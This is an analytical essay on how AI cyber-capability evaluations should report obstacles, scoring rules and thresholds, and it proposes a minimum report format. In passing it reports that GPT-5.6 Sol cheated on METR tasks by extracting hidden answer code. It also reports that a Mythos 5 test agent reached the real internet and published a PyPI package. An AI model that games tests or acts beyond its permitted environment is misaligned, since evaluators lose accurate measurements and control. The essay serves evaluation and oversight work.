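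UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) states that the models compromised the network "without human help" and with their cyber safeguards disabled. "Without human help" is accurate, but a reader could easily mistake it for a claim about unaided attacks on real companies, which would involve obstacles the range left out.

In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that the model "meets or exceeds" Claude Mythos 5.1 on all the cyber evaluations in the card. Anthropic had earlier used the same phrase to compare Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5, the model in the PyPI run. These comparisons are useful for tracking progress, but readers have to look up the conditions of every test to learn what the scores imply about a real attack. The comparisons also don't show whether Opus 5.5 would register an account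 faster than Mythos 5 did.

Anthropic adds that it sees "no indication" that Opus 5.5 can develop novel offensive capabilities. In August, OpenAI reported preliminary results for GPT-6 Astra and said it "cannot rule out" the Critical level, the highest in its safety policy. Both phrases could be true of the same evidence. If a sign-up form stopped an agent in every run before it reached the difficult part of an attack, the evaluator would have no indication that the agent could do the rest, but couldn't rule it out either. A report should therefore state how far the agent got before it stopped.

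Scoring rules vary too. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved nine of ten long attack scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. In the benchmarks that Epoch AI compiled, some scores count only the first attempt, while OpenAI's cyber ranges count a success if any of 16 attempts works. An agent that succeeds on 10% of attempts would score about 81% under the 16-attempt rule if its attempts were independent.

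### Could an obstacle keep a model below a threshold?

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working exploits for them "without human intervention". It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal".

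Both conditions describe an agent working alone, but operational obstacles affect them differently. A model can develop an exploit on a laboratory copy of the software without an email account or a phone number, so failing at a sign-up form can't keep it below the threshold if it meets the first condition. The second condition requires the model to carry out the attack, so an obstacle could matter there.

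The wording would matter most for a model that is poor at finding new flaws but good at combining known weaknesses and deceiving people. Suppose such a model could carry out a serious attack only if somebody gave it a phone number. On a literal reading, a criminal who supplies the number has given the model more than a goal, so the model stays below Critical because it lacks a phone number, which costs a few dollars.

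OpenAI may not read its policy so literally. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) paraphrases the first condition as what a model can do "with the right tools and access" and "without a person guiding each step". A person who confirms one text message intervenes, but doesn't guide each step. The post's charts also show results with access through Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for defensive security work, where the model has looser restrictions than in the public version. These results are closer to an assisted estimate, at least in terms of model access.

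OpenAI also says its safeguards have to cover both criminals who use the model and a model that takes harmful actions by itself. The unaided wording suits the second danger, but it is a late warning for the first, because a model that can help a criminal carry out an attack often can't carry one out alone. A lower threshold reduces this problem, because a model that narrowly misses Critical can still have strong safeguards if it is rated High, one level down, as OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol.

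OpenAI's thresholds for biological weapons show that one policy can cover both models that help people and models that act alone. A model meets the High threshold if it gives novices meaningful help. It meets the Critical threshold if it either helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or completes the whole engineering process without human intervention. A cyber threshold could similarly have one condition for an agent alone and another for an agent whose user has a phone and a bank account but no hacking skill.

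#### How refusals changed a biology score

The biology tests also show how much a result can depend on how evaluators count a single obstacle. GPT-6 Astra refused many questions in a 60-question test of laboratory troubleshooting and scored 63%, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as an indicator of High capability. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI published both figures and treated the model as having High capability.

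OpenAI describes the adjusted scores as a conservative upper bound, which seems right, since the model would probably have got some of the refused questions wrong. For several of its Critical-level tests, OpenAI instead ran a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained not to refuse. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, the ordinary model scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35. On a test of which animal cells certain viruses can enter, the scores were 0.42 and 0.45. These results show that removing an obstacle and measuring again can change a score much less than giving the model credit for refused questions. They don't show that the 90% is too high, because that figure comes from a different test, the one with many refusals.

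### METR's three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example of how to report a result that depends on the scoring rule (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

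| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It warns that discarding the attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, and that the highest figure is far beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably. It still concludes from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model isn't significantly ahead of the best existing models.

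Cheating and operational obstacles raise different issues, but in both cases evaluators must decide how to count the affected runs. Suppose an agent completes an attack in 20 of 100 runs, fails at the technical work in 30, and gets stuck at a registration page in 50. Its success rate is 20% if the stuck runs count as failures, 70% if they count as successes, and 40% if the evaluator discards them. The evaluator could also give the agent an account in each stuck run and let it continue. If it then finishes 15 of the 50, the assisted success rate is 35%. In this example, discarding the stuck runs gives too high a figure because the agent finishes only 30% of them when given an account, compared with 40% of the other runs.

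Anthropic now asks outside testers to have a monitor end any run in which the agent breaks the stated rules, such as by leaving the permitted network. Some agents will break them trying to get past an obstacle, so evaluators will probably have to decide more often how to count these runs. The report should give the number of runs the monitor ended and the results under each way of counting them.

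### A minimum report

A useful report could be short. The table lists seven things it should contain and the closest existing practice for each. "Proposed" means that the reports discussed above don't yet do this systematically for cyberattacks.

| Item | Status | Closest existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles present and absent | Partly existing | UK AISI's statements about missing defenders |
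| Results with each obstacle removed | Proposed | OpenAI's biology scores with and without refusals |
| Human interventions | Partly existing | OpenAI's rules for the experts in its browser test |
| All budgets, including clock time | Partly existing | OpenAI's stated limits on ExploitGym |
| Time lost to each obstacle | Proposed | Anthropic's timeline of the Mythos 5 run |
| Attacker assumed | Proposed | OpenAI's "novice" in its biology threshold |
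| Renewal date | Proposed | Anthropic's revised rating of alignment risk |

For each of the five kinds of obstacle, the report should state whether the agent faced a real obstacle or a simulated one, whether the evaluators removed the obstacle, or whether the task never involved it. An agent that was given an email account and an agent that never needed one both avoid the registration page, but only the first agent's result depends on the evaluators' help. Siddik proposes that evaluators list the agent's tools, credentials and network connections before a run, and test the connections. He proposes this mainly to keep agents contained, but the list would also show readers what the agent had.

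Such a list is becoming more important because Anthropic now asks testers to run cyber evaluations without internet access by default. This is a sensible response to the incidents of 2026, but it means most tests will contain no real registration pages. Anthropic also wants evaluators to confirm that every task is solvable, which would reduce failures caused by broken targets.

To show how much the obstacles matter, evaluators need results with each one removed separately and with all of them removed together, since removing one at a time can be misleading. Suppose an agent has no phone number and is also too slow to use a texted code before it expires. Supplying a phone number alone doesn't help, and neither does extending the time limit alone, so each obstacle seems unimportant. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time when evaluators do both, removing both obstacles accounts for the whole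 improvement.

The list of human interventions should include small ones, such as restarting a program, telling the agent that its target was too easy, or sending an automatic reply that encourages it to continue. Readers can then decide whether the named attacker could have done the same. If evaluators write only that people gave "minimal" help, readers have to rely on the evaluators' judgment.

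Budgets should cover tokens, actions, money, clock time and attempts. Omitting clock time can make a slow agent look as dangerous as a fast one, and omitting the number of attempts can hide the difference between a 10% success rate and an 81% one. The report should also give the amount of each budget that the agent used, because an agent that stops after a tenth of its budget has a different problem from one that runs out.

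A log of time lost to obstacles is the item that takes the most work, but it may also be the most useful for forecasting. If an agent spends 70% of its actions on sign-up forms, a better browsing tool could improve its results considerably even if its hacking doesn't improve. The evaluator could label each action as technical work, a specific obstacle or "unclear", and record when the agent first identified what was stopping it. Anthropic already asks testers to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity, so much of the data should exist.

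The report should also describe the assumed attacker, because otherwise it can't explain why the evaluators removed some obstacles and left others. The description should be as specific as "a person with $500, a phone and no hacking skill". If the report only says "a moderately resourced actor", two readers could disagree about whether the attacker has fifty email accounts.

#### When the estimate needs renewing

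Estimates of cyber capability go out of date quickly. The Decoder reports that in November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could handle was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, and two models then beat the faster trend. Over half a year, the length would grow by a factor of 1.7 at the first rate and 2.4 at the second.

Six months therefore seems too long to rely on an old result, and three months might be a reasonable default. Events such as a better scaffold, a redesigned registration check or a serious incident should trigger a new estimate sooner. Anthropic has already revised one of its risk ratings after incidents. In July, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still described the alignment risk of an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as "very low". Anthropic later raised its overall rating to "low", citing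 greater uncertainty after the disclosures about how models had behaved in cyber tests.

An unaided estimate may need renewing more often than an assisted one, because it depends on websites as well as on the model.

### A sample entry for the Mythos 5 run

The public record of the Mythos 5 run is unusually detailed, but it fills only part of the minimum report.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Claude Mythos 5, with cyber safeguards off |
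| Test | One run of a capture-the-flag task, April 2026 |
| What the model was told | That it was in a simulation with no internet access; a misconfiguration had left the internet open |
| Real obstacles | Registration checks; need for an email address, phone number and money; expiring tokens, according to press accounts; removal of the package by PyPI |
| Defenders in the simulated company | Unknown |
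| Result | Published the package; apparently didn't capture the flag |
| Results with each obstacle removed | Unknown |
| Human interventions | None reported |
| Budget used | 1,881 actions; roughly 10 to 34 hours, the range for Anthropic's four incidents |
| Budget allowed | Unknown |
| Time lost to obstacles | About 475 labelled actions on email, phone and money; up to 1,326 in total; minutes unknown |
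| Attacker assumed | Unknown; an agent working alone is the closest fit |
| Renewal date | Unknown |

The most serious gap is that the results with obstacles removed are unknown, so nobody can say how the run would have gone for a criminal who already had a PyPI account. The agent would have saved many actions, but it might have used them on further attacks or stopped at a later point.

The entry also shows why evaluators should keep full logs of tests that seem to have failed. Anthropic began reviewing its old transcripts only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion in July, about three months after the run.

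### The costs of fuller reporting

The minimum report requires more runs, because an evaluator studying five kinds of obstacle needs seven conditions: all present, all removed, and each removed in turn. GPT-6 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range cost $429 and took 42.6 hours, so 12 runs in each condition would cost about $36,000 and produce nearly 3,600 hours of activity to monitor. Testing every combination of the five would take 384 runs and cost about $165,000.

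Even 12 runs per condition would reveal only large effects. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 80% to 60%, an evaluator would need about 80 runs per condition, which would cost $240,000 across all seven conditions. A large developer can afford this, but an outside tester may not have the money or the time. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 for its September evaluation of the model's ability to do AI research. METR also stated that it wasn't checking compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. It would help if other testers stated this kind of limit as clearly.

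Evaluators can reduce the amount of testing by first comparing runs with all the obstacles present to runs with all of them removed. If the results are similar, testing the obstacles separately is less urgent. Evaluators can also save a run just before an obstacle and continue it several times from there, with and without help, instead of repeating the earlier stages. Because the continued runs share a beginning, they provide less information than the same number of fresh runs.

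Some of the details could help attackers. A log that named the email provider with the weakest checks would help criminals, and the provider would probably learn about it at the same time as they did. Readers need to know what kind of check the agent faced, how many attempts it made, how long it took and whether it succeeded, but not the provider's name or the agent's method. OpenAI similarly published the times and results of its browser test but withheld the product's name and how the exploit worked. An independent reviewer could check the full log, and the evaluator could warn the provider privately.

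Commercial secrecy can also limit a report. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A developer could reasonably object to publishing details of its scaffold, but it seems to have less reason to withhold how many phone numbers an agent was given.

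Readers may also repeat a figure without its conditions, as Epoch AI describes happening with Claude Mythos Preview. Some people argued that the model was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5. They were right on some tests, but those tests had used an early version, and the version Anthropic gave to its partners was much stronger. The only condition missing was the model's version, which is far easier to repeat than a list of obstacles.

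Presenting results together with their conditions can help. METR published its scores for GPT-5.6 Sol together and declined to recommend any of them, which made it easy for eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) to keep the conditions in its headline and give both the 11.3-hour and the 270-hour figures near the top. An evaluator could do the same with obstacles by writing "8% alone, 54% with accounts supplied" wherever the result appears. Some readers will still quote only the number that suits them, but anyone who checks the source will find the other one in the same sentence.
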